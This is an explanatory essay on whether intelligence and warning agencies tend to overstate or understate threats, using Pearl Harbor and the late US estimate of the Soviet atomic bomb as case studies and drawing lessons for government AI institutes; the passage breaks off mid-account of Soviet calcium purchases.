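# Do security agencies err toward alarm or reassurance? Intelligence surprises, threat inflation and the outlook for AI institutes

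## What does it mean for a warning agency to err toward alarm or reassurance?

Governments employ people to warn them of dangers. The United States had a National Intelligence Officer for Warning from 1978 to 2011, Britain's Cabinet Office has an Assessments Staff that warns of threats to British interests, and NATO runs an Intelligence Warning System for crises that are still some way off. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) lists all three as examples of state-funded warning systems. Since 2023 several governments have also set up AI institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, to test advanced AI systems and report on their capabilities and risks. These institutes are new, so we have to judge how they are likely to go wrong from the record of older agencies, which people read in opposite ways.

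One reading starts from threat inflation, the habit of presenting a danger as greater than the evidence warrants. Such complaints about AI are common. Lind (2026), in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, argues that existing law, with some modification, can deal with whatever threats AI brings. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, take the word "technopanic" from an earlier article by Thierer that tied such panics to threat inflation. Lind was writing about regulation, not AI institutes, but the charge can be extended to them because, as Rosenberg (2025) argues in *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, an organisation set up to deal with one threat has a particular incentive to keep that threat looking serious enough to justify the organisation. Rosenberg's example is the US National Counterterrorism Center, but an AI institute fits the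 description about as well.

The other reading starts from major surprises: Pearl Harbor in 1941, the Soviet atomic test of 1949, the October 1973 war and the attacks of 11 September 2001. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026), which is mostly about new technology, cites all four. It also cites the Chinese AI system DeepSeek, which upset an American assumption that China could not produce competitive AI at scale. If these cases are typical, the main risk is that an AI institute will understate dangers and report them too late.

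### The two errors, and threat inflation

An agency errs toward alarm when it judges a danger more likely, larger or sooner than it proves to be, and toward reassurance when it judges the danger less likely, smaller or later. The everyday names for these errors are overestimation and underestimation, and critics of a reassuring agency also speak of complacency. For events that either happen or do not, a miss is an event that happens without a warning, and a false alarm is a warning of an event that does not happen. An agency may miss an event even though it judged the odds correctly, because those odds fell below its warning threshold, the probability at which it issues a warning.

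Counting a forecaster's errors can lead to a quite different verdict from weighing them by their consequences. *Analysis, War, and Decision* (Betts, 1978) repeats a story about a man who worked in the research department of the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Every year worried colleagues came to him with predictions of war, and every year he told them there would be none. "I was only wrong twice," he reputedly said. His record was excellent by count, but the two errors were his failures to predict the world wars.

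False alarms are also harder to count than they seem, because a warning can prevent the attack it predicts. If analysts predict an attack and the defender mobilises, the attacker may call off the operation because it has lost surprise. The prediction then turns out to be wrong because the warning worked. Betts takes this paradox from Avi Shlaim's study of the 1973 war, and Ikani quotes a stronger version, that "most successful warnings appear to be false alarms". That is surely too strong as a general rule, because plenty of warnings concern attacks that nobody was planning. Still, any raw count of false alarms includes some warnings that worked, so it overstates error toward alarm by an amount that outsiders can seldom work out. Misses, in turn, are overrepresented in published case studies because, as Ikani observes, intelligence successes are less visible than failures and often stay classified.

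Writers disagree on whether threat inflation requires bad faith. Rosenberg reserves the term for knowing exaggeration in order to persuade. He calls it "threat emphasis" when a speaker sincerely believes the threat is massive and plays on fear to get action, and misperception when a speaker has simply misjudged the threat. The distinction makes moral sense, but as Rosenberg admits, it is hard to draw without knowing what the speaker thought. Brown University's *Threat Inflation, Russian Military Weakness, and Resulting Nuclear Paradox* (2022) uses a looser definition, "speech that gives an exaggerated sense of danger", which leaves out intent. This definition is more useful for judging agencies, because historians can compare a statement with the evidence behind it far more often than they can establish a motive.

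A warning is inflated if it overstates the evidence available at the time, and wrong if it doesn't match what happened afterwards. An agency may therefore overstate thin evidence and turn out right, or read good evidence soberly and turn out wrong. Likewise, someone who complains of inflation can be right about the evidence and still end up further from the outcome than the people accused. AI policy already has an example. In 2023, O'Shaughnessy's *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* warned that leaders were hearing speculative claims about superintelligence in an environment that rewarded hype. That may have been a fair comment on the evidence at the time, but the essay also suggested that gains from more data and computing power might soon run into limits, and its technical doubts have not held up well.

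### Events, capabilities and intentions

Arguments about alarm and reassurance tend to confuse three kinds of judgment. An event warning is a judgment about whether and when something, such as an attack, will happen. A capability estimate is a judgment about what an actor or a technology can do now, or will be able to do by a given date. A judgment of intention is about what an actor plans to do. The three are easy to confuse because an attack requires both capability and intention, so an event warning usually includes implicit judgments about both.

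An agency can err toward alarm on one question and toward reassurance on another, as an invented case shows. An agency watches a neighbouring state that claims a disputed island. It estimates that the neighbour has 60 landing craft ready for use, when the true number is 20. It also judges that the neighbour's government wants a negotiated settlement, when the cabinet has already decided on force. Despite this judgment, the agency warns of a landing in May because the neighbour's exercises look so much like preparations, and nothing happens. In September it gives no warning, and the troops land. The agency erred toward alarm on capability and toward reassurance on intention, and its record on the event itself was one false alarm and one miss. Critics could call it alarmist by citing its estimate of landing craft or complacent by citing the September landing, and would have their facts right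 in either case.

Real lists of surprises mix the categories in much the same way. Langan Riekhof and Lin divide strategic surprises into surprise attacks, new capabilities, novel uses of existing weapons, and behaviour that observers did not expect. Under unexpected behaviour they include both the Soviet launch of Sputnik, where Americans had underrated Soviet technology, and the Iraqi weapons of mass destruction that American forces failed to find. A 2002 National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), a formal joint judgment of the US intelligence agencies, had said that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes, which was an error toward alarm. A long list of surprises can therefore include threats that turned out not to exist as well as dangers that analysts underrated.

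In *Strategic Surprise*, a 2025 exchange with Avner Barnea on the website of Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, the Israeli scholar Azar Gat argues that no country can stay on alert for everything its enemies are able to do, least of all one that relies on calling up reserves. Governments therefore have to guess at their enemies' intentions and discount some of what they could do, and each discount could lead them to err toward reassurance. Barnea proposes plotting the probability of an attack against the harm that would follow from getting the probability wrong, so that an unlikely but ruinous attack still prompts precautions. An agency can also err by judging the odds about right but badly underrating the damage.

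The same division applies to AI institutes. When an institute tests whether a model can break into a computer network, it is making a capability estimate. If it said that criminals would use such a model to shut down a hospital system within the year, that would be an event warning. Intention has a looser counterpart, which covers what people with access to the model want from it and how the model tends to act when it has no instructions on the point. Three of the four great surprises were attacks. The fourth, the Soviet bomb, was a question of capability and date, so it most resembles an AI institute's routine work.

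### Whose error?

"The agency" in these arguments may mean any of several groups. Central analysts, such as those at the CIA, write for the president and other senior officials. Military service intelligence works for an army, navy or air force, whose own plans and budget depend on the size of the threat. Political leaders receive the analysis and decide what to tell the public. Commanders decide whether to put forces on alert. Even among American analysts, missions, customers and professional identities depend largely on which agency employs them, according to the National Academies.

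*Analytic Culture in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a study by the anthropologist Rob Johnston, draws on hundreds of interviews and on observation of working groups. In his 2005 foreword to the study, Gregory Treverton writes that analysts usually did limited brainstorming based on earlier analysis, and that the process put much more weight on avoiding error than on imagining surprises. This habit would carry forward any error in the previous estimate, whether that estimate was too reassuring or too alarming.

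The two sides of the dispute are, to a fair extent, talking about different people. The best-known stories of threat inflation are mostly about leaders. Rosenberg opens with President Truman's 1947 campaign for aid to Greece and Turkey, which the diplomat Dean Acheson later conceded had sometimes needed rhetoric "clearer than truth", and with a memo in which Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told his staff to "keep elevating the threat". The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* likens threat inflation to a theatrical device that American leaders use to win support for a policy. None of this establishes what the analysts had written. The great surprises are popularly remembered as the analysts' failures, although Betts concluded that leaders' psychology was the main cause of the major failures and that leaders often dismiss correct estimates.

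Commanders face a constraint that the others do not, because forces take time to mobilise. Ikani, drawing on James Wirtz's work on the Tet Offensive in Vietnam, describes a point after which a warning yields diminishing returns even if it reaches the right person. An accurate and honest warning can therefore be of little use to a commander if it arrives too late.

### Why "intelligence failure" has no agreed meaning

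Scholars disagree about what counts as an intelligence failure, which is unsurprising given how many people are involved. Koshinsky (2021) reviewed more than 210 sources for *Defining Intelligence Failure* and found 33 definitions. *The Victims of Success* (2025) defines it as an inability "to perceive and defend against security threats" that results from incomplete collection or faulty analysis. This definition traces the failure to intelligence work, but it also includes defence, which is mostly the job of people outside intelligence.

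Gomez (2025), in *What We Mean When We Call Something an Intelligence Failure*, argues that the term has become too broad. Gomez says people use it for failures to predict, policymakers' failures to act, and failures elsewhere in government, though only some of these belong to the intelligence services. Policymakers are free to disregard an assessment, and analysts who push too hard come close to advocating a policy. Betts takes nearly the opposite view, calling intelligence failure "inseparable from policy failure" because analysis and decisions shape one another throughout. Betts describes how governments work more convincingly, but measuring whether an agency leans toward alarm or reassurance requires separating its errors from those of policymakers and the rest of government, as Gomez does.

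A warning can fail at four stages. Collection fails when nobody obtains the information that matters. Analysis fails when people misread the information they have, often because false leads surround it. Communication fails when a sound judgment reaches the wrong person, arrives late or is too vague to use. Response fails when a leader or commander understands the warning and does nothing. Ikani similarly grades analysis, process and political reception separately, each from full success to complete failure. In Ikani's case studies, the grades often differ within a single episode.

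Gomez uses two estimates to illustrate how little the single label "failure" conveys. A 1990 estimate correctly judged that Yugoslavia would break up amid ethnic violence, but it had no apparent effect on American policy. In 1962 analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union would not put missiles in Cuba, but the same estimate advised continued surveillance, and American intelligence found the missiles.

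Failures at different stages are not equally good evidence of whether an agency errs toward alarm or reassurance. A misreading by analysts is direct evidence about their judgment. An ignored warning may show an error toward reassurance, but the error was made by whoever ignored it. A gap in collection may involve no judgment of the danger, although the decision not to look can rest on one. Anyone who cites a famous surprise as proof that agencies are complacent first has to show which stage failed.

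### Three answers the evidence could support

The first possible answer is that agencies lean toward alarm. Evidence for this would have to show that their own estimates, not just their leaders' speeches, predicted more danger than materialized across many judgments. The incentives Rosenberg describes could plausibly produce such a lean. Officials usually suffer more for underrating a threat than for overrating it, though not always. In 2012, for example, Mitt Romney suffered politically for calling Russia the main geopolitical threat to the United States. If this answer is right, readers of an AI institute's reports should discount its warnings.

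The second answer is that warning agencies lean toward reassurance. Gat offers apparently very strong evidence for this: in the twentieth century, about a dozen wars opened with an attempted surprise attack, and every attempt succeeded. But the count includes only attacks that went ahead, so it leaves out feared wars that never came and plans that a timely warning spoiled. Barnea replies with warnings that proved right, including the American and British warning to Ukraine of the 2022 Russian invasion. Gat's own position is milder than the count suggests, since he also holds that warning is not all or nothing. If this second answer is right, an AI institute's calm reports would be the ones to distrust.

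The third answer is that the lean depends on the kind of judgment, the actor making it, who bears the consequences of a mistake, and perhaps which mistake came last. Ikani notes that Paris and Berlin doubted the American warnings of 2022 partly because of the false claims about Iraq two decades earlier, so one government's error toward alarm contributed to an error toward reassurance in two others. A single policy can also contain both errors. The AI Now Institute's *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* argues that officials and companies invoke an unproven arms race and speculative fears of extinction to justify rushing unreliable AI into military use. If that is correct, the same people are too alarmed about their rivals and not alarmed enough about their own systems. In an overall average, such errors could cancel out and look like good judgment. If the lean does vary in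 these ways, no single correction would suit everything an AI institute publishes. A reader would have to ask whether each finding concerned a capability or an event, and who stood to lose if it was wrong.

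## Why was the attack on Pearl Harbor a surprise?

At 7:55 a.m. on Sunday 7 December 1941, Japanese aircraft attacked the American Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii. Six carriers had crossed the North Pacific undetected and launched 353 planes in two waves. The attack killed about 2,400 people and sank or badly damaged eight battleships. Pearl Harbor is the standard example of an error toward reassurance, and probably the best documented one, because Americans investigated it so many times. A commission led by Supreme Court justice Owen Roberts reported first, and the U.S. Senate (1942) printed its findings seven weeks after the attack. The U.S. Congress' *Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack* (1946), the report of a joint committee, lists seven earlier inquiries.

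*Advancement of Rear Admiral Kimmel and Major General Short* (Dorn, 1995), a Pentagon official's later review of the case, found that by late November 1941 American leaders thought conflict with Japan was imminent. They were unsure only about when and where it would begin.

### What Washington knew

In 1940 American codebreakers cracked PURPLE, a code that Japan's Foreign Ministry used for diplomatic messages. The resulting intelligence, called Magic, let a small circle in Washington follow Japanese diplomacy closely. They learned that Tokyo wanted its negotiations with the United States settled by 29 November 1941, because after that things would happen "automatically". On 2 December they learned that Japanese embassies and consulates in several cities, including Washington, had orders to destroy most of their codes. Both facts appear in *The Primary Purpose of National Estimating* (Ford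 1991), which opens with an imaginary intelligence estimate dated 4 December 1941. Ford says that each alarming fact in the estimate was known to at least one American officer at the time.

The National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor* explains that Magic had a large gap because Japan's army and navy used their own codes, and American analysts could not yet read enough of them. The US Navy followed Japanese ships mainly by their radio signals. On 2 December Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, learned that several carriers had been silent for more than two weeks. Naval intelligence officers in Hawaii had no sign that the carriers were at sea, so they concluded that the ships were in home ports, but the carriers were already on their way to Oahu.

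The closest thing to a clue about where Japan would attack was Tokyo's instruction to its agents in Hawaii to report exactly where ships lay in Pearl Harbor. Officials in Washington had the instruction but did not pass it to Kimmel or to General Walter Short, the army commander in Hawaii. Dorn thinks that this and other Magic material might have led the two men to see Hawaii as a likely target. The instruction looked less significant then than it does now, because Japanese agents were also reporting on Clark Field in the Philippines and on other bases, and the codebreakers gave low priority to traffic between Tokyo and its Honolulu consulate.

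Officials in Washington disagreed even about whether war was close. On 27 November Stanley Hornbeck, one of the State Department's chief experts on East Asia, offered odds of five to one against war with Japan by 15 December, three to one against war by 15 January, and even money on war by 1 March, which put the chances at about 17, 25 and 50 per cent. By the same day, the heads of the army and navy had reached a much gloomier view. War came ten days later. That alone doesn't prove Hornbeck was badly calibrated, since events with a one-in-six chance do happen.

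### The warning of 27 November

That day Admiral Harold Stark, the Chief of Naval Operations, told Kimmel to consider his message "a war warning". Stark expected a Japanese move within the next few days and named the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula and possibly Borneo as targets. Short received a vaguer message, sent in the name of General George Marshall, the army's Chief of Staff. It said that hostile action was possible at any moment and that, if war could not be avoided, the United States wanted Japan to commit the first overt act. It told Short to carry out reconnaissance and take any other measures he thought necessary, without alarming civilians.

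The War Department had drafted this text for General Douglas MacArthur in the Philippines and changed it only slightly for Hawaii, according to *The Pearl Harbor Attack*, a chapter of the US Army's official history. The order to reconnoitre suited MacArthur, but in Hawaii the navy was responsible for distant searches over the sea, so Short assumed that someone had worded the order badly.

Short's standing procedure gave him three levels of alert. The first guarded against sabotage, the second added air and naval attack, and the third added invasion. Within half an hour he chose the first and cabled back: "Report department alerted to prevent sabotage. Liaison with Navy." He later explained that he feared sabotage most, had no information about a threat from outside, and would have had to disrupt training under either higher alert. Further messages from Washington on 27 and 28 November stressed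 sabotage and seemed to confirm his choice. At the main airfields the army kept its planes close together, as it usually did, which made them easier to guard but also easier to bomb.

Nobody in Washington objected to Short's reply, and he took the silence for approval. The Army Pearl Harbor Board, which took testimony in 1944, showed in *Critical Period* that the commanders in the Philippines, Panama and the western United States had answered similar messages with stronger measures than Short's. Someone comparing the four replies could have noticed the difference. The Secretary of War had initialled Short's reply, and Marshall could not remember whether he had read it.

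Earlier on 27 November Kimmel had asked his war plans officer, Captain Charles McMorris, about the chances of a surprise raid on Oahu. McMorris answered "none", and no one in the room disagreed. The meeting was about a proposal from Washington to send half of the army's effective fighters on Oahu to Midway and Wake Islands, which suggests that Washington did not expect a raid on Oahu either. Kimmel had about fifty long-range patrol planes, but he preferred to get them ready for war rather than wear them out on partial searches. Short assumed that the navy was searching the distant approaches, and Kimmel assumed that the army was running its radar fully, but neither asked the other.

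The radar ran from four to seven each morning. On 7 December a trainee operator stayed on after seven and, at about 7:02, detected a large flight of planes some 130 miles to the north. He reported it at 7:20 to an inexperienced lieutenant, who knew that American planes might be in the area and took no action. This is the most famous missed warning of the day, but interpreting the report correctly would have given the defenders only 35 minutes to prepare. According to Dorn, the army's fighters were on four hours' notice and its anti-aircraft ammunition was stored some way from the guns. The ships would have benefited more from the warning, though even without it their gunners were firing within about five minutes of the first bombs.

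The navy had an earlier chance to raise the alarm at about 6:45, when the destroyer *Ward* and a patrol plane sank a midget submarine near the harbour entrance. Under standing orders, an unidentified submarine in those waters counted as a warning of a larger attack. The naval staff was still checking the report when the bombs fell, and nobody had thought to tell the army.

### The raid that planners had foreseen

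American officials could imagine the attack without Magic. In January 1941 Frank Knox, the Secretary of the Navy, wrote that a war with Japan could easily begin with a surprise attack on the fleet at Pearl Harbor. He ranked air bombing and torpedo planes as the first two dangers, and sabotage third. Kimmel and Short received copies. In the same month Joseph Grew, the ambassador in Tokyo, passed on a rumour that Japan was planning such an attack. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto had only begun to propose the idea that January, so the rumour may have matched his plan by chance.

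The most exact forecast came from Major General Frederick Martin, who commanded the army's planes in Hawaii, and Rear Admiral Patrick Bellinger, who commanded the navy's patrol aircraft there. They judged that the most likely and most dangerous form of attack on Oahu was an air raid at dawn, and saw "a high probability" that it would come as a complete surprise. The Hawaiian command sent a joint air estimate to Washington in April 1941, according to the *Index of Exhibits* to the later congressional hearings. The carrier *Saratoga* had already shown in the American exercises of 1938 that a surprise raid on Pearl Harbor could work.

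After the attack nearly everyone, including Martin, swore that he had not expected it. The Army Pearl Harbor Board found the contrast with these papers startling. Martin and Bellinger had judged what form an attack on Oahu would probably take and whether Japan could carry it out by surprise, but they had not predicted that Japan would attack. The Board therefore went too far when it concluded that the responsible men had "all expected an air attack" beforehand. By autumn, American planners were also absorbed in reinforcing the Philippines, and *The Pearl Harbor Attack* recounts that the danger of a carrier raid on Oahu had almost dropped out of their immediate concerns.

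Some of their confidence was reasonable. The commanders in Hawaii thought Japan would not risk its carriers so near the Pacific Fleet, and Japan's own Naval General Staff had similar doubts for much of 1941. It generally opposed Yamamoto's plan until at least late August and approved it only on 20 October, although war games had suggested that Japan might lose two carriers and a third of the planes. The water in Pearl Harbor was also thought too shallow for torpedoes dropped from aircraft, and in February Stark told Kimmel that he did not need nets against them. Stark may well have been right then, but his estimate was out of date by early October, when Japanese engineers solved the problem with wooden fins. Ford thinks Americans also assumed that Japan could not drop torpedoes in such shallow water because they could not do it themselves. That is a clear case of mirror-imaging, the assumption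 that another actor reasons or develops as one's own side does.

Racial prejudice lowered estimates of Japanese skill further. Officers in East Asia had sent home accurate reports on the Zero fighter and a powerful new Japanese torpedo, but navy headquarters dismissed them because it thought such weapons were beyond Japanese abilities. Fletcher Pratt, a respected writer on naval war, claimed in 1939 that the Japanese were incompetent pilots and blamed, among other things, defects of the inner ear and a shortage of mechanical toys in childhood. Kimmel later told a lawyer for one of the inquiries, using a racial insult, that he had never thought the Japanese could manage such an attack so far from home. In *Pearl Harbor*, an article for the CIA, Northridge considers this false stereotype the main reason for the failure. He points out that foreign observers of Japan's war in China had seen its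 forces perform well, so better evidence was available.

Official estimates also tended to underrate Japan. In late November army intelligence judged that Japan was overextended and, for the moment, could not concentrate enough force anywhere to ensure victory. General Henry Arnold, who led the army's air forces, believed that no Japanese carrier plane could catch one of the new B-24 bombers, but the Zeros soon proved him wrong. The contempt was not universal, though. In September army intelligence had rated Japan's navy much more highly, and the work of Martin and Bellinger makes sense only if they thought Japanese pilots could reach Oahu and do serious damage. Prejudice explains much of the error about capability but less of the error about where Japan would attack, because American officers also had good evidence of an attack somewhere else.

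### Signals, noise and missing evidence

The most influential explanation comes from Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at the RAND Corporation, in *Pearl Harbor* (1962). She separated signals, the information that pointed to the real danger, from noise, the irrelevant or conflicting information around it. American officials had plenty of information. "Never before have we had so complete an intelligence picture of the enemy," she wrote (quoted in the Los Angeles Times, *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94; wrote Pearl Harbor study*). But different agencies held different pieces, bureaucracy delayed some, and secrecy kept others from people who needed them. Much of the information pointed to a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia, and it became obvious which pieces mattered only after the attack.

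Much of this noise was accurate. Officers who read the naval movements as preparation for a southern offensive were correct, since Japan attacked several other targets, including the Philippines, on the same day as Hawaii. But they mistakenly treated the southern offensive as the whole plan.

False alarms had led people to take warnings less seriously. In July Short had ordered a full alert after a fairly mild warning, and nothing had happened. More warnings followed in October and November. Short later testified that the series had tended to "weaken the probability" of immediate war, which seems to mean that each quiet week made the next warning less convincing. In Washington Colonel Rufus Bratton, who ran the Far East section of army intelligence, used Magic to predict that hostilities would begin on 30 November. He lost credibility when that day, a week before the attack, passed quietly.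 Knox reported that on the morning of the attack Admiral Claude Bloch, who commanded the naval district, wondered whether the submarine report meant that war had started, but dismissed the idea because so many earlier contacts had come to nothing.

In *The Intelligence Failures of Pearl Harbor*, the historian of codebreaking Kahn (1991) replied to Wohlstetter that no intercept had named the target. If he is right, better analysis of Magic would not have revealed the raid, and the failure was in collection. American codebreakers could not read the naval messages that mattered, and nobody was searching the sea north of Oahu. Kahn's objection is strong against the popular view that the United States already had all the information it needed and only failed to put it together. It is weaker against Wohlstetter's broader argument, because signals did not all have to come from intercepts or name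 a target. The missing carriers and the dawn-raid study were enough to justify a higher alert, even if they were not enough to predict the attack.

Ford's imaginary estimate puts the scattered evidence in one document. Even so, most of his fictional analysts judge an early attack on American targets unlikely. A minority gives at least an even chance that Japan will attack the Philippines and Hawaii, and everyone agrees to send a much more urgent warning. Ford wrote with hindsight, so his estimate proves nothing about what real analysts would have concluded. Still, sharing the evidence seems more likely to have produced a divided estimate and a more urgent warning than a confident forecast of an attack on 7 December.

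Dahl, in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, disagrees with Wohlstetter in another way. After comparing intelligence failures with successes, he argues that imagination and better analysis matter less than precise tactical intelligence and leaders willing to act on it. One of his comparisons is with the Battle of Midway, six months after Pearl Harbor. In December 1941 the navy's codebreakers in Hawaii, under Commander Joseph Rochefort, had been unable to tell Kimmel where four Japanese carriers were. By the time of Midway they could read some of the messages in the Japanese naval code JN-25, and they worked out that Midway was the target. Commanders prepared for the attack, and American planes sank four carriers. Better collection clearly helped, but it wasn't the only change, because commanders in 1942 also needed little persuading that Japan could mount a distant carrier attack.

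The events of the morning of 7 December make it hard to choose strictly between the two theories. The submarine and the radar contact were specific tactical warnings, and officers explained both away. Dahl would say that the officers were not receptive. Wohlstetter's account helps explain why. They had seen so many false submarine contacts, and knew of so many friendly planes, that they could dismiss both warnings. Precise intelligence would have reduced the noise, but it would still have had to reach someone prepared to believe that Oahu was in danger.

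### The claim that Roosevelt knew

Some writers have accused President Franklin Roosevelt of knowing about the raid and letting it happen to bring the United States into the war, but no one has proved it. The wish for Japan to commit the first overt act sounds suspicious, but the same message told Short not to let that policy jeopardise his defence. *The Pearl Harbor Attack* concludes that Roosevelt and his advisers expected war and were as surprised as the commanders in Hawaii by where it began. Their subordinates acted as if they did not expect an attack there. They had proposed moving half of Oahu's effective fighters elsewhere, and twelve unarmed bombers from the mainland arrived during the attack. Roosevelt also did not need a disaster, since a raid on an alert and well-defended fleet would have been just as much an act of war.

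### What kind of error was it?

By the end of November, most American leaders were close to right about Japan's intention to go to war, but they erred toward reassurance about the danger to Hawaii and Japan's ability to strike so far away. Short also erred toward alarm, because he prepared for sabotage that never came. Both errors continued after the attack. That night, defenders all over Oahu reported parachutists and hostile ships that did not exist, and some patrols fired on each other. The service chiefs believed that Japan had used at most three carriers and 180 planes, about half the true force.

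Warning failed at every stage, so Pearl Harbor offers some support for almost any theory of surprise. Collectors lost track of the Japanese carriers, and analysts underrated Japanese skill. Washington did not share the ship-location instruction with Hawaii. Marshall's final warning on 7 December went by commercial telegraph and reached Short hours after the attack. Dorn judged that Short and Kimmel had nonetheless received enough warning to justify more vigilance than they showed.

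Pearl Harbor is weaker evidence about how a specialised warning agency behaves, because the United States did not have an effective one. The army watched Japan's army and the navy watched Japan's navy. When William Donovan recommended a central intelligence authority in 1941, the head of army intelligence told Marshall that it would be very disadvantageous to the War Department, "if not calamitous". Commanders and staffs with other work to do made most of the decisive misjudgments about Oahu. Short was training troops and preparing bombers for the Philippines, and Kimmel was preparing a fleet to go on the offensive. A higher alert would have immediately interfered with that work.

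## Why did American analysts expect the Soviet atomic bomb too late?

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Five days earlier, American analysts had circulated a report that gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1950 as the earliest possible one. By then the United States had the central intelligence agency it had lacked in 1941. The Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE), part of the new CIA, was supposed to combine intelligence from the armed services and the State Department and to estimate, among other things, when the Soviet Union would have a bomb.

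### How the estimate hardened

Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005) traces the estimates through declassified files. The first, of 31 October 1946, was one paragraph in a survey of Soviet weapons. ORE's analysts expected a Soviet bomb to reach "the stage of production" between 1950 and 1953, but cautioned that such forecasts were "at best educated guesswork". In December 1947 they doubted that the Soviets could produce a bomb before 1953 and were almost certain that they could not before 1951. In July 1948 Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the CIA's director, sent President Truman the estimate that lasted, the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948). It gave mid-1950 as the earliest date by which a bomb was "remotely possible" and mid-1953 as the most probable date.

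Steury remarks that with analysis the projections became "more precise but less accurate". In 1946 the analysts gave a range of dates without favouring any of them, and the range began only four months after the actual test. By 1948 they had singled out a date at the far end of that range. The likely reason is that most of what they could learn concerned obstacles, so more research gave them more reasons to expect delay. They could study ore deposits and equipment shortages, but Soviet espionage and Stalin's priorities were hidden from them.

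The question had also changed from production in the 1946 estimate to the first completed bomb in the 1948 estimate. The Soviets did not make bombs in quantity until 1953, according to Burr (2009), who edited a collection of documents on the test for the National Security Archive. The 1946 estimate, read literally, may therefore have been about right. The historian Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, calls this the problem of specification. Forecasters could say "five years" in good conscience in 1945, 1947 and 1949 because they rarely specified whether they meant a working reactor, a test or a stockpile. Gordin sees the same vagueness in forecasts of artificial general intelligence.

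### The American timetable

There are two ways to obtain the explosive material for an atomic bomb. One is to separate uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, from natural uranium. The other is to put uranium metal in a reactor, which turns some of it into plutonium, and then extract the plutonium chemically. The first Soviet bomb used plutonium.

American analysts could see almost none of the Soviet work, since they had no agents inside the Soviet Union and Soviet scientists had stopped publishing on the subject. Many of the analysts came from the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, and they made estimates the way engineers do. *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*, an account by Lowenhaupt, who was one of them, describes the method. Engineers work out the minimum time each task needs, then judge how far the work is likely to slip. The minimum gave the earliest date for a Soviet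 bomb, and the expected slippage presumably explains the gap between that date and the most probable one.

The analysts based their earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb on the American record. In June 1947 they judged that the Soviets had enough uranium metal for, at most, a very small reactor like the one American scientists had started in December 1942. The first American bomb test followed about 31 months later, in July 1945. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, which the analysts called "the absolute lower limit" for a Soviet bomb.

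Lowenhaupt writes that the estimates of 1948 and 1949 assumed the first Soviet reactor had started in mid- to late 1947. It had actually started on 25 December 1946, which he learned only later. If the analysts had known the true date, the American timetable would have led them to expect a bomb in August 1949, the month of the test.

Steury argues that the American project was not a valid guide to how long the Soviets would take, because they could draw on published American information, spies and German scientists, and knew for certain that a bomb would work. This is true, but the Soviets also had poorer ore and an economy damaged by war. The advantages and handicaps seem to have roughly cancelled out, which no analyst could have counted on. Espionage alone saved the Soviets a year or two, according to Burr. As late as July 1950, the CIA did not believe that the Soviets had gained anything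 from penetrating the Manhattan Project.

American habits misled the analysts more clearly about the type of reactor. Some reactors use graphite to slow the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction, and others use heavy water. By mid-1949 the analysts had proof of a large Soviet heavy-water programme. In a note accompanying the estimate of 1 July 1949, Gordon Arneson of the State Department wrote that there were not even low-grade rumours of suitable Soviet graphite, though he did not rule out a graphite reactor. If the Soviets were relying on heavy water alone, they could not have a bomb before mid-1951.

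But Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet project, had told Stalin in 1946 that he had chosen graphite because it was quicker, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. Lowenhaupt thinks the analysts had a good clue to this in the Soviets' orders for materials pure enough for a graphite reactor, since a heavy-water reactor can tolerate many more impurities. However, the Americans used equally pure uranium in both types and assumed that the Soviets might do the same, which was mirror-imaging on a narrow technical point.

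Arneson's note also shows that the estimate was meant to be cautious. He wrote that military planners put a premium on being safe, and so assumed that the Soviets would solve their remaining problems reasonably quickly. He added that reliable intelligence now supported what had been educated guesses. Yet eight weeks before the test, the estimate still erred toward reassurance by predicting the bomb too late.

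### Uranium and export controls

Analysts assumed too late a start for the reactor, which explains most of the error in their earliest date for the bomb, mid-1950. The three further years to mid-1953 came from delays they expected, mainly from a shortage of uranium.

The Soviets really were short of uranium. The Combined Development Trust, an Anglo-American body, controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, by Gordin's figure. The best ore in American hands was at least half uranium, whereas Soviet ore often contained only one or two per cent. But American analysts mistakenly relied on prewar geological surveys to judge how much uranium the Soviets could find. Uranium had few uses before the war, so few people had looked for it. By 1946 the Soviets were mining deposits in the Urals that Western analysts had no direct evidence of.

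In July 1948 the CIA concluded that its estimates of Soviet uranium ore reserves had been too low. It raised the number of bombs it expected the Soviets to have by 1955 but kept mid-1953 as the probable date of the first. If scarce ore was a main reason to expect a late bomb, the higher estimates should have brought that date forward at least a little.

The analysts also trusted export controls. From April 1946 the United States restricted exports of equipment that might help the Soviets produce uranium, and it blocked a large order for vacuum pumps. A CIA report of March 1948 relied heavily on the assumption that the controls were working. Lowenhaupt is unsure whether they slowed the Soviet project, but he is certain they pushed Soviet industry to make a wider range of goods itself. His group had helped arrange the controls, which may have made it easier for the group to believe they worked.

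### The calcium from Bitterfeld

In December 1946 a chemical engineer told the Americans in Berlin that a plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, had begun making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day for the Soviet Union. By mid-January 1947 the analysts knew that the Soviets wanted 30 tons a month, distilled to make it exceptionally pure. Calcium that pure can be used to turn uranium compounds into metal for a reactor. American firms made only three to five tons of calcium a year for non-atomic purposes, so the Soviets were ordering about 70 to 120 times as much.

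The case grew stronger in 1947. A source inside the plant supplied documents showing that three rail cars of calcium had left on 26 July for Elektrostal, near Moscow, where the German uranium specialist Nikolaus Riehl was working. The Americans also obtained samples, and a laboratory in Iowa found the distilled calcium pure enough for atomic use.

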